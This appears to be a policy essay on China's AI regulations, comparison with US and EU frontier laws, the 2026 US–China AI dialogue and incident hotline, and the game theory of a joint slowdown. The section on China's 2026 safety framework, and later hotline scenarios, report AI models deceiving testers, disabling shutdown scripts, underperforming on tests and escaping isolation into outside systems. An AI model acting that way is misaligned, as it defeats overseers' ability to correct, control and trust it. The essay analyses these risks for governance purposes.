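The next set of rules took effect on 10 January 2023 and covers what Chinese regulators call "deep synthesis", which includes face swaps, cloned voices and text from chatbots. The rules require providers to verify users' identities, for instance by phone number or identity card, before letting them publish anything. Providers must also review what users type and what the system produces, keep logs, and report illegal content to the CAC.

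Content that could mislead people, such as a cloned voice, needs a conspicuous label that nobody may remove. Tools that edit faces or voices need a security assessment, as do tools for making scenes that might affect national security or the "national image". The provider can do the assessment itself or hire a specialist. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment and filing before listing it.

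These rules set no fines of their own and leave punishment to other laws. If officials find a significant information security risk, they can still tell the provider to stop posting updates, registering users or offering related services. This is the closest thing to an emergency brake in the two older sets of rules, but it applies only to services, so officials couldn't use it to halt a training run.

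### Generative AI and later rules

The CAC and several other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI on 13 July 2023, effective 15 August, according to *China's New AI Regulations*, an overview by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Providers must use lawful training data, respect intellectual property, prevent discrimination and work to make answers accurate. Their models must also uphold "core socialist values". If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and a filing.

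The measures again refer to other laws for penalties. Where those laws have no applicable penalty, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. A draft from April 2023 included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, but the final version dropped them.

Carr describes these duties fairly but omits an exemption that matters a great deal for her argument. The measures don't apply to companies, universities or research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. DeepSeek could therefore train the most capable model in the country and use it internally to help build the next one without filing under these measures. Recursive self-improvement of this kind was Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down.

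In 2023 the Chinese government planned to send a general AI law to the legislature. No such law passed that year, and regulators have kept adding narrower rules. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, notes that many observers call this a "vertical" approach, with separate rules for each technology, in contrast to the European Union's "horizontal" approach, in which one law covers most uses of AI.

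Several later rules fit the same pattern:

- Since December 2023, ethics committees at universities and companies have had to review research that carries ethical risks. Outside experts must review some projects again, including highly autonomous decision systems for uses that could endanger people's safety.
- Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content under measures from four agencies, as Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports.
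- Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has had an article on AI. It promises state support for research and computing power, along with better monitoring of risks, but gives developers no specific safety duty.
- In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for AI companions, products that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users.

The ethics reviews come closest to regulating frontier research, because they apply before anyone offers a product. But they depend heavily on a committee inside the organisation doing the research, and the list of projects that need a second review does not include using AI to build more capable AI.

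### A chatbot provider before launch

Guangzhou's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes two procedures for a company that has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot, one for the algorithm and another for the model.

The company first registers on the CAC's website and waits for officials to accept its details. It then submits a signed commitment, a description of how it manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment and the summary it will publish.

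The model takes more work. The company asks the provincial internet office for a form and prepares a security assessment, user agreement and privacy policy. It also hands over its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Finally, it creates test accounts for the officials, some with its extra content filters switched on and some without, so they can see both what the public would see and what the model would answer without those filters.

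The provincial office checks the documents and tests the chatbot. If the chatbot fails, the company changes the documents or the model and tries again. If it passes, the office sends the case to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents again and runs its own technical evaluation. A company that passes gets a filing number, which the CAC publishes. One that fails at this stage has to restart the model filing.

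Companies that don't train models can follow a simpler process. If the Guangzhou company had built its chatbot on a model that had already passed, such as one of Alibaba's, it could have registered the service without submitting a security assessment.

Before launch, the company also has to build in labels for AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require a visible label that users can easily notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The visible label must also appear in any picture a user downloads. The company must also check users' identities at sign-up, usually through a mobile phone number.

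The term "filing" is rather misleading. For recommendation algorithms, it is fairly close to simply notifying officials, but for a new public chatbot it works more like a licence, because officials test the product and can refuse it.

The Chinese legal scholar Liu Tianlong (2025) writes in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that the legal nature of algorithm filing is disputed, that its required contents are unclear and that the public has no proper way to see the information. Another Chinese law article, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, finds that the authorities don't fully carry out their own filing duties, and recommends random inspections and more information sharing between agencies.

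Still, the system has practical effects. Several hundred generative AI services had completed model filing by the end of 2025. In spring 2025, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 apps and other products in a campaign against the misuse of AI. For a small developer, removal from the app stores is a much worse punishment than a $14,000 fine.

### What the assessment measures

The security assessment shows most clearly what worried the Chinese government when it designed the system. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document on how to do the assessment, and a version of it later became a national standard. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

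A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The 5 percent limit stops companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

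The document's introduction tells providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for people using it to make malware and biological or chemical weapons. But none of the 31 risks covers a model that escapes or copies itself, and the document sets no pass mark for either.

A 90 percent pass rate suits chatbots' answers much better than agents' actions, so adding a few questions about escape would not solve the problem. If one answer in ten is offensive or wrong, users can complain and the company can improve its filters. An agent that breaks out of its test environment once in every 1,000 tasks might do serious harm the first time. It would also have about a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 test tasks without escaping (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, it would escape about 1,000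 times daily.

The rules Carr cites for 2022 and 2023 therefore deal mainly with content, privacy, consumers and workers. Some of them would help a little in an AI emergency. Logs make it easier to find out what happened, and regulators can act faster if they already have a company's contact details and test accounts. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, also require network operators to report serious ones within hours. A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would have to report a comparable break-in, whether a person or a model carried it out.

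### The safety framework of September 2026

Carr's stronger example is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which does deal with loss of control. It came out on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay and the same day the Foreign Ministry criticised fearmongering. The timing is probably a coincidence, since the framework is the third yearly edition and appeared at the opening of an annual cybersecurity event.

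China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes the framework to "the Chinese government". 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) specifies that TC260 issued it under the CAC's guidance. The framework is therefore a considered official view of the risks, but not a law.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes dangers in terms that Anthropic might have used. It warns that a model may break rules to complete its task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers and hide what it can do. It cites industry reports of models that edited or disabled their shutdown scripts, and of others that performed badly on purpose once they noticed a test. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and invaded real outside systems to improve their test scores. It names no company, but this last example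 closely matches what OpenAI's models did in July.

The framework also describes the weaknesses of open-weight models more frankly than Chinese state media do, listing the same ones that worry American safety advocates. It criticizes closed models too, because outsiders have trouble auditing them and can't adjust their rules.

One of the listed risks, under supply chains, looks out of place. TC260 complains that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. A sudden loss of software updates could make a system less safe, but a shortage of Nvidia chips is a very different problem from an agent that won't shut down, and it would probably slow the development of such agents. The Global Times had made the same complaint about Amodei's essay the day before.

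The framework describes AI innovation as the "first priority" and the prevention of risk as the starting point and goal of its work. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision and correct their mistakes. It also calls for continuous monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which the October guidance later ordered officials to set up. It would grade risks by how a system is used, how intelligent it is and how many people use it, with stricter measures for higher grades. It includes separate guidance for developers and a long appendix on agents.

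Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV that the framework was not mandatory, but that regulators could use it as a ruler to measure companies against, according to 华侨网's reprint of the interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A Chinese company that needs the CAC's permission to launch its next chatbot has good reason to follow the CAC's advice, even where no law requires it to.

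But a standard of this kind works best on what regulators already examine. The CAC has much less chance to assess a model that a company trains for internal use and never asks to launch.

Carr supports her account of the framework by quoting the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which described it as an attempt to advance frontier safety "without the need for heavy handed regulatory interventions". Carnegie published that analysis in October 2025, so it can't be about version 3.0, although a reader of Carr's article would naturally think it was. The remark also fits her argument badly, because she cites it to show that China regulates frontier risks, while Carnegie was describing an effort to deal with them without much regulation.

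### Safety testing at Chinese companies

Chinese developers might test for dangerous capabilities voluntarily even if the law doesn't require it. Zhipu joined an international set of commitments in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments that included testing their models for safety. But nobody could fine a company for breaking either set of commitments.

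DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 in Nature reports tests for harmful answers, bias and resistance to attempts to get round safeguards. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher once it added an outside filter. These tests were useful, but most were about what the model would say, so they give little idea of what an agent built on R1 would do if given a computer and a difficult task.

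The best public Chinese work comes from a state-backed institute rather than a company. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations of leading Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. It used a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception and self-replication, but no model crossed it for cyberattacks or AI research.

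The Laboratory's work shows that Chinese researchers can test for the dangers Amodei describes, including the one that Chinese law covers least. But the results are a year older than Kimi K3 and the models that attacked Hugging Face.

Regulators see gaps as well. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, as saying that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to assess the strength of models' safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the same outlet that the framework combines companies' self-assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Li was describing how the framework is designed to work, which doesn't conflict with Wang's account of the present. But Wang's remark makes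 it hard to argue that China already has the testing Amodei wants.

Chinese companies may do more safety testing than they publish. They have less reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to write long public safety reports, since neither their customers nor Chinese law demands them. Outsiders have much less evidence about safety work at Moonshot or DeepSeek than at Anthropic, and they can't tell from that evidence how much the work itself differs.

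### The duties in California, New York and the European Union

Carr writes that many functions "presented as urgent aspirations in the US" already exist in China. Some also exist in the United States, where California, Illinois and New York have passed laws requiring leading developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks. Carr mentions the Trump administration's efforts to limit state regulation, but not what the state laws contain. The European Union, presumably part of Amodei's group of democracies, also has binding rules for the most capable models.

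| Law | Covers | Main duty on extreme risks | Reporting incidents | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | AI services for the public in mainland China | None specific | Illegal content, to the authorities | Warnings, suspension, fines under other laws |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
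| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, more for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models and reduce systemic risks | Without undue delay | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These laws apply according to the size of the training run or the developer, while China's measures apply according to a service's influence on the public. China's measures would not cover a powerful model that only a laboratory's staff can use, but California's law still could. A popular children's chatbot built on a small model would fall under China's measures but not California's law.

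California's law is the most useful comparison for Amodei's worries. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, and it lists models evading their developers' control as one possible cause. A large developer's safety framework must cover models the developer uses only internally, including the risk that such a model evades human oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of these internal risks, and the Chinese measures contain no equivalent provisions.

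Still, California's law mostly requires companies to write and follow their own safety rules. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has probably obeyed the law, and a $1 million fine is small for a company that earns billions. Chinese officials, unlike California's, can test a chatbot and block its release to the public.

The European Union has stronger powers over frontier models than either. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, even if it is still in training. The Commission can request documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, order its withdrawal from the European market. These duties also apply to Chinese companies that offer a large enough model in Europe, so Moonshot may have clearer legal duties on loss of control under EU law than under Chinese law.

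None of the four laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. If China's rules don't count as a slowdown, the American and European ones don't either. Amodei was asking democracies to adopt something that they, like China, didn't yet have.

### What this means for the pace of frontier development

Carr's article shows that China does not let its AI companies do as they like. China required generative AI providers to undergo a security assessment before any American state had a comparable law on frontier AI, and Chinese officials use their powers. The article also supports Shultz's complaint that Amodei had no evidence for treating Chinese developers as careless.

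But Amodei put China last because he expected an agreement on pace to be hard to reach and verify, not because he thought China had no regulations. China's rules on labels, filing and recommendation algorithms don't make such an agreement easier to verify. Carr shows that China regulated AI services early, but treats this as an answer to a question about frontier development.

In 2023, a Chinese rule delayed the public release of a leading product, Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot, by months but did not stop the company's research. Baidu presented the chatbot in March but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, when the first approvals came through. In June, while it was still waiting, Baidu announced a stronger version of the underlying model.

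A delay in release can still slow research, because a company without customers earns less to spend on computers. This may have mattered for Chinese start-ups in 2023. It matters less now that approval is routine, and much less for companies that release open-weight models worldwide, since the measures apply to services for the public in mainland China.

Carr is partly right that the Chinese mechanisms "perform some of the same functions" as Amodei's embedded evaluators. Both let someone outside the company test a model, and the Chinese officials have more power, because they can keep a chatbot off the market while METR can only publish a critical report. But the officials mainly see a product nearly ready for launch, whereas embedded evaluators would also see its training and models the company might never sell. The 2022 rules also require Chinese inspectors to keep commercial secrets. A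 foreign government would therefore learn very little from a filing number when deciding whether to trust a Chinese promise to slow down.

Carr's case is strongest on what China could do next. The country already has provincial offices that test models, a national office that checks their work, and companies that are used to seeking approval. The CAC could add tests for hacking, deception and self-copying to the existing assessment without building a new system, which would give China something close to Amodei's capability checkpoints. US law has no equivalent procedure that covers every new chatbot.

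To cover AI-driven AI research, Beijing would also have to end the exemption for models that developers keep to themselves. That would be a bigger step, since it would bring officials into the laboratories the government is urging to innovate faster. In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says he thinks China has its own reasons to want stronger controls, and points to State Security Minister Chen Yixin's call for a "comprehensive security barrier" around AI. A government that worries this much about losing control of public opinion might well come to worry about losing control of an AI system. So far, it has issued binding rules to address its concerns about public opinion, but mostly guidance on losing control of AI.

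## The Trump–Xi summit of September 2026

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September 2026, twelve days after Amodei's essay appeared. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They did not agree to slow AI development, which Trump had ruled out ten days earlier.

### Washington's answer to Amodei

Trump responded twice on 14 September. In his Truth Social post about needing only a strong and smart president, he also wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Jensen Huang put Trump's call on speakerphone that day, and Trump told the conference audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Forlini reported in Fortune.

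House Speaker Mike Johnson, who thought AI companies could regulate themselves, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both prioritized keeping the American lead. But Bessent had earlier said that distillation would always keep China behind, which implied that American companies had room to slow down.

Trump had sounded more open to joint limits in May. After meeting Xi in Beijing that month, he said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on biological, nuclear, cyber and other risks, according to *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article for a pro-Trump advocacy group. But the official accounts of the meeting contained little about technology. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government explicitly mentioned the two countries' technology competition.

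### Expectations before the meeting

On 11 September, the day before the essay, Sam Altman tried flattery, telling Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they struck a deal on AI safety. In May, Salvador's headline had already raised the possibility of a prize for Trump. The prospect might have encouraged Trump to sign something with Xi, but a deal could win the prize without slowing AI development.

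The experts Forlini consulted did not expect a slowdown. Paul Triolo thought any agreement was "a long way" off. He was too pessimistic if the incident channel counts as an agreement, but neither government has since announced a common way to test models. George Chen said Xi was unhappy with recent American moves to contain China's progress in AI, robotics and drones.

Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing" from a company trying to keep "a vanishing market lead". Chinese models had trailed by a fairly steady number of months, so the lead was not obviously vanishing. Babic also thought the essay's "conniving and childish" framing made it unlikely to influence Xi's agenda, and he seems to have been right about the agenda.

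Chen expected the leaders to consider an agreement not to turn AI into a weapon. He also expected them to explore principles for keeping AI models away from criminals and terrorists who might attack banks or power grids. Both proposals concern the misuse of AI. They overlap with the easiest item on Amodei's list, a ban on plainly dangerous uses, but don't address the pace of development.

Officials did most of the work on AI during trade talks the weekend before the summit. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Xinhua called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive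 in a report that China Daily carried as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

### Two accounts of the same agreement

The White House published the summit's results late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on Saturday. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which match almost sentence for sentence, so the two teams had evidently negotiated a common text.

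| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Hotline | Bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | Bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |
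| Pace of AI development | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two governments' statements differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence". This is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so it does not mean the systems far more capable than humans that Evan Hubinger was worried about. The Chinese ministry then wrote "AI" throughout its own English text, so either there was no such agreement or Beijing ignored it. The difference probably matters little in practice, because both governments seem to mean the same technology.

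The missing definition of what the channel covers matters more. If it is only for threats to national security, as the American proposal suggested, the July break-in at Hugging Face might have been too minor to qualify. If it covers any model that gets into someone else's computers, American companies alone would have had several qualifying cases in 2026.

AI was seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The ministry said separately that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither government explained how the military arrangement would relate to the AI channel, although a cyberattack by an escaped model could involve both.

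Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to the Manila Times report *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a November Reuters report in The Straits Times.

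Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, set a further limit, writing on X that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. Beijing had been offering global governance since July. The two governments had therefore agreed to talk but not on what the talks might lead to.

### What the hotline can do

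Berkowitz writes that some commentators compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The two superpowers set up that teleprinter line in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It gave each leader a quick and authentic way to tell the other what was happening.

An AI hotline could do the same for an accident that looks like an attack. Suppose AI agents escape from a Chinese company's test and break into the computers of an American hospital group. American investigators trace the intrusion to Hangzhou and suspect Chinese intelligence. A prompt message from Beijing explaining that a test had gone wrong, with details that help the hospitals block the agents, could prevent retaliation and limit the damage.

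A useful warning would have to contain at least:

- which model is responsible and roughly what it can do
- when it escaped and which networks it has reached
- how to recognise its activity
- whether anyone can still shut it down

All of this is embarrassing, and some of it is sensitive. The first item might reveal a capability that the other government did not know about, and the last would tell a rival that a company had lost control of its system. The published texts do not require either side to disclose any of it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

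The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, a government could still misread a technical failure as an attack. Washington and Moscow partly addressed this problem in 1971 by promising to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. That agreement required them to report a fairly well-defined event, whereas the AI channel so far has no duty to report and no definition of what should be reported.

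A government also can't report an incident until it knows about it, and in July even OpenAI took days to notice one. Once a company finds out, Beijing might be able to send a warning sooner than Washington, if it chose to, because China's reporting deadlines are much shorter than California's, and companies in California report to the state government rather than Washington.

A warning sent through the channel helps only if the other side answers the call and believes it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A government could also use a warning about a rogue model to cover for a deliberate cyberattack, so the recipient would want evidence. The channel would also connect only Washington and Beijing. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian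 Medicare statistics service in June, and the channel would not have helped the Australian government.

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Both governments could use the hotline as agreed while their companies doubled the size of their training runs every few months. The Cold War hotline did not limit missiles either. The first SALT agreement, Amodei's model for a speed limit, came nine years later, and by then the Soviet Union had added more than a thousand intercontinental missiles.

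A hotline does not slow the leading country's AI development or require inspectors, which helps explain how Trump could reject a slowdown on 14 September and accept a hotline on the 24th. For the same reasons, Xi's acceptance of the hotline is very weak evidence that he would accept limits on Chinese models.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump brought American technology executives to the White House to sign a one-page safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

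The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", which was roughly what Johnson had recommended two weeks earlier. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so stricter federal rules remain possible. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

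The accord and the first step of Amodei's plan both involve outside evaluators, but Amodei wanted governments to require them, and wanted limits on the rate of progress to follow. Nothing in Basu's account of the accord suggests such a limit, so a company could accept all four layers of auditing and still release its next model as soon as it was ready.

No Chinese company or official signed the accord, and it was not among the results of the summit, although the similar names may cause confusion. Trump also signed an order that day making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, describes the order as separate from the accord.

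The accord might have mattered to Beijing as proof of the binding rules on American companies that the CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuantantian had demanded in August, but a voluntary page with no legal penalties is poor proof. Trump also seemed to lose interest in cooperation that week. By 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

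### The November talks

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, The Straits Times reports.

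Exchanging testing methods would go further than a hotline because it addresses a model's dangers before the model causes harm, and it could give both countries a common way to measure those dangers. But Bessent was describing American expectations, and EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might begin with small exchanges of technical information that wasn't sensitive, though distrust could hinder even those.

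On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Amodei had asked in September for a crackdown on this kind of remote access. He did not get the ban he wanted, because Chinese buyers could still get licences for Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. But Washington had moved towards his requests about China while refusing the slowdown that was supposed to go with them. On this point, the policy fitted the claim by the Global Times's experts that both American camps would end up containing China.

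Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. They held hands and hugged briefly, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control. Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

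The meeting produced one new understanding on AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He first said this covered "any military decisions" but then referred to "major" operations. The narrower version would leave armies free to let a drone choose its own targets in a skirmish. The new understanding extends a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

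Like the hotline, it would not slow AI development. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Both governments had promised a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, they had not announced a date for it, and Bessent had described the leaders' meeting itself as advancing the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

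## Whether a joint slowdown could be agreed

Washington and Beijing could agree to a joint slowdown only if each preferred it to carrying on and could find out whether the other was cheating. Neither government had proposed such a deal by early December, but Amodei's essay started an argument about whether one was possible. Some commentators thought any slowdown would help China win. Others thought Amodei's talk of a Chinese threat made a deal harder to reach.

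### Slowing down as a gift to China

Elliot Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an article for the British site UnHerd. He thinks the way to win at AI is either to create the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or to reach superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model all require someone to be in charge, whereas anyone can take an open-weight model and develop it further. He writes that China already leads in open-weight models and that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. He thinks this lead gives China great leverage over the developing countries that adopt its models.

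Leavy is right that open-weight models don't allow this kind of control. But American companies could give away models some months behind the frontier, where the best Chinese open-weight models are. His argument about superintelligence assumes that whoever builds it first will control it, which Amodei doubts. Amodei's condition that American companies slow down only as far as their lead allows addresses part of the worry, but it depends on reliable estimates of that lead.

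Hal Brands, an American foreign policy scholar, was more optimistic. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, published the same day as Leavy's article, he argued that the United States could slow down without losing its lead over China.

### What it means to lead

Bauschard thinks "leading in AI" matters only if it changes what one country can do to the other. For example, a Chinese system might be able to attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or repair. He would want to know whether such an advantage worked outside a benchmark, survived countermeasures and lasted beyond the next model release.

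Bauschard's question matters for negotiations because governments can write a rule about a specific ability, such as autonomous hacking, and test models for it. They can't easily write one about a general lead, and Beijing has no reason to sign a treaty that promises the lead to America. Bauschard also warns that a large American lead could provoke Beijing, citing a 2025 FP Analytics report that mentions a possible move against Taiwan or attempts to disrupt American AI work.

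Shultz accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. He thinks the founder of a technology company shouldn't make diplomatic recommendations, especially ones that inflame tensions with the country America most needs to work with on catastrophic risks. He adds that the United States is the country currently relying on AI for military dominance, and that Anthropic enthusiastically supports its armed forces. But he welcomes the embedded evaluators and is glad that Amodei got his rivals talking.

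Amodei's wish to widen America's lead was easy for the Global Times to attack. But the United States had been restricting China's access to chips since 2022, which gave Beijing far more reason for distrust than his essay did.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, as concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Beijing would give up little by agreeing to a limit on superintelligence, because it wasn't pursuing it. But Beijing ordered faster innovation and breakthroughs in core technologies in its October guidance, so it might still object to a broad limit on frontier models.

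### Who would set the pace

Karpf objects to letting a company set the pace, even one whose chief executive he believes has a conscience. Amodei compares evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because governments force them to, with the threat of large fines. He expects evaluators will either earn salaries like those of Anthropic's engineers, paid by people invested in the company, or earn much less and eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

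His objection applies even more strongly between countries. Beijing would hardly accept a report from evaluators Anthropic had chosen as proof that American companies had slowed down. It would want the US government to require the inspections and punish companies that broke the rules, neither of which Trump's voluntary accord does.

Companies would also need to agree on what counts as slow. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie Endowment interview, Leicht and Singer (2026) list several things a rule could limit: what models can do, how companies allocate their computing power, or how they divide resources between serving customers and building new systems. Anton Leicht said the industry had hardly discussed the substance of Amodei's ideas. If American companies can't agree on a definition, American diplomats have no precise proposal to make to China.

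### Each country's choices

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, analyses a pause as a game between a leading country and a follower. In the table below, the United States is the leader and China is the follower. The American payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | China pauses | China carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
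| **United States carries on** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In this example, each country values survival at 1 and full control of AI at a further 4. If both pause or both keep developing AI, they share control equally. If only one pauses, the other gets full control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if neither does. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

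Without inspections, each country does better by not slowing its AI development, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although they would have got 2.5 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Inspections can change the result, because if inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the payoff from complying. Encouragingly, this means the inspectors don't have to be nearly perfect. But at that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of going undetected, and a government that feared military defeat would probably want a much higher chance of catching it.

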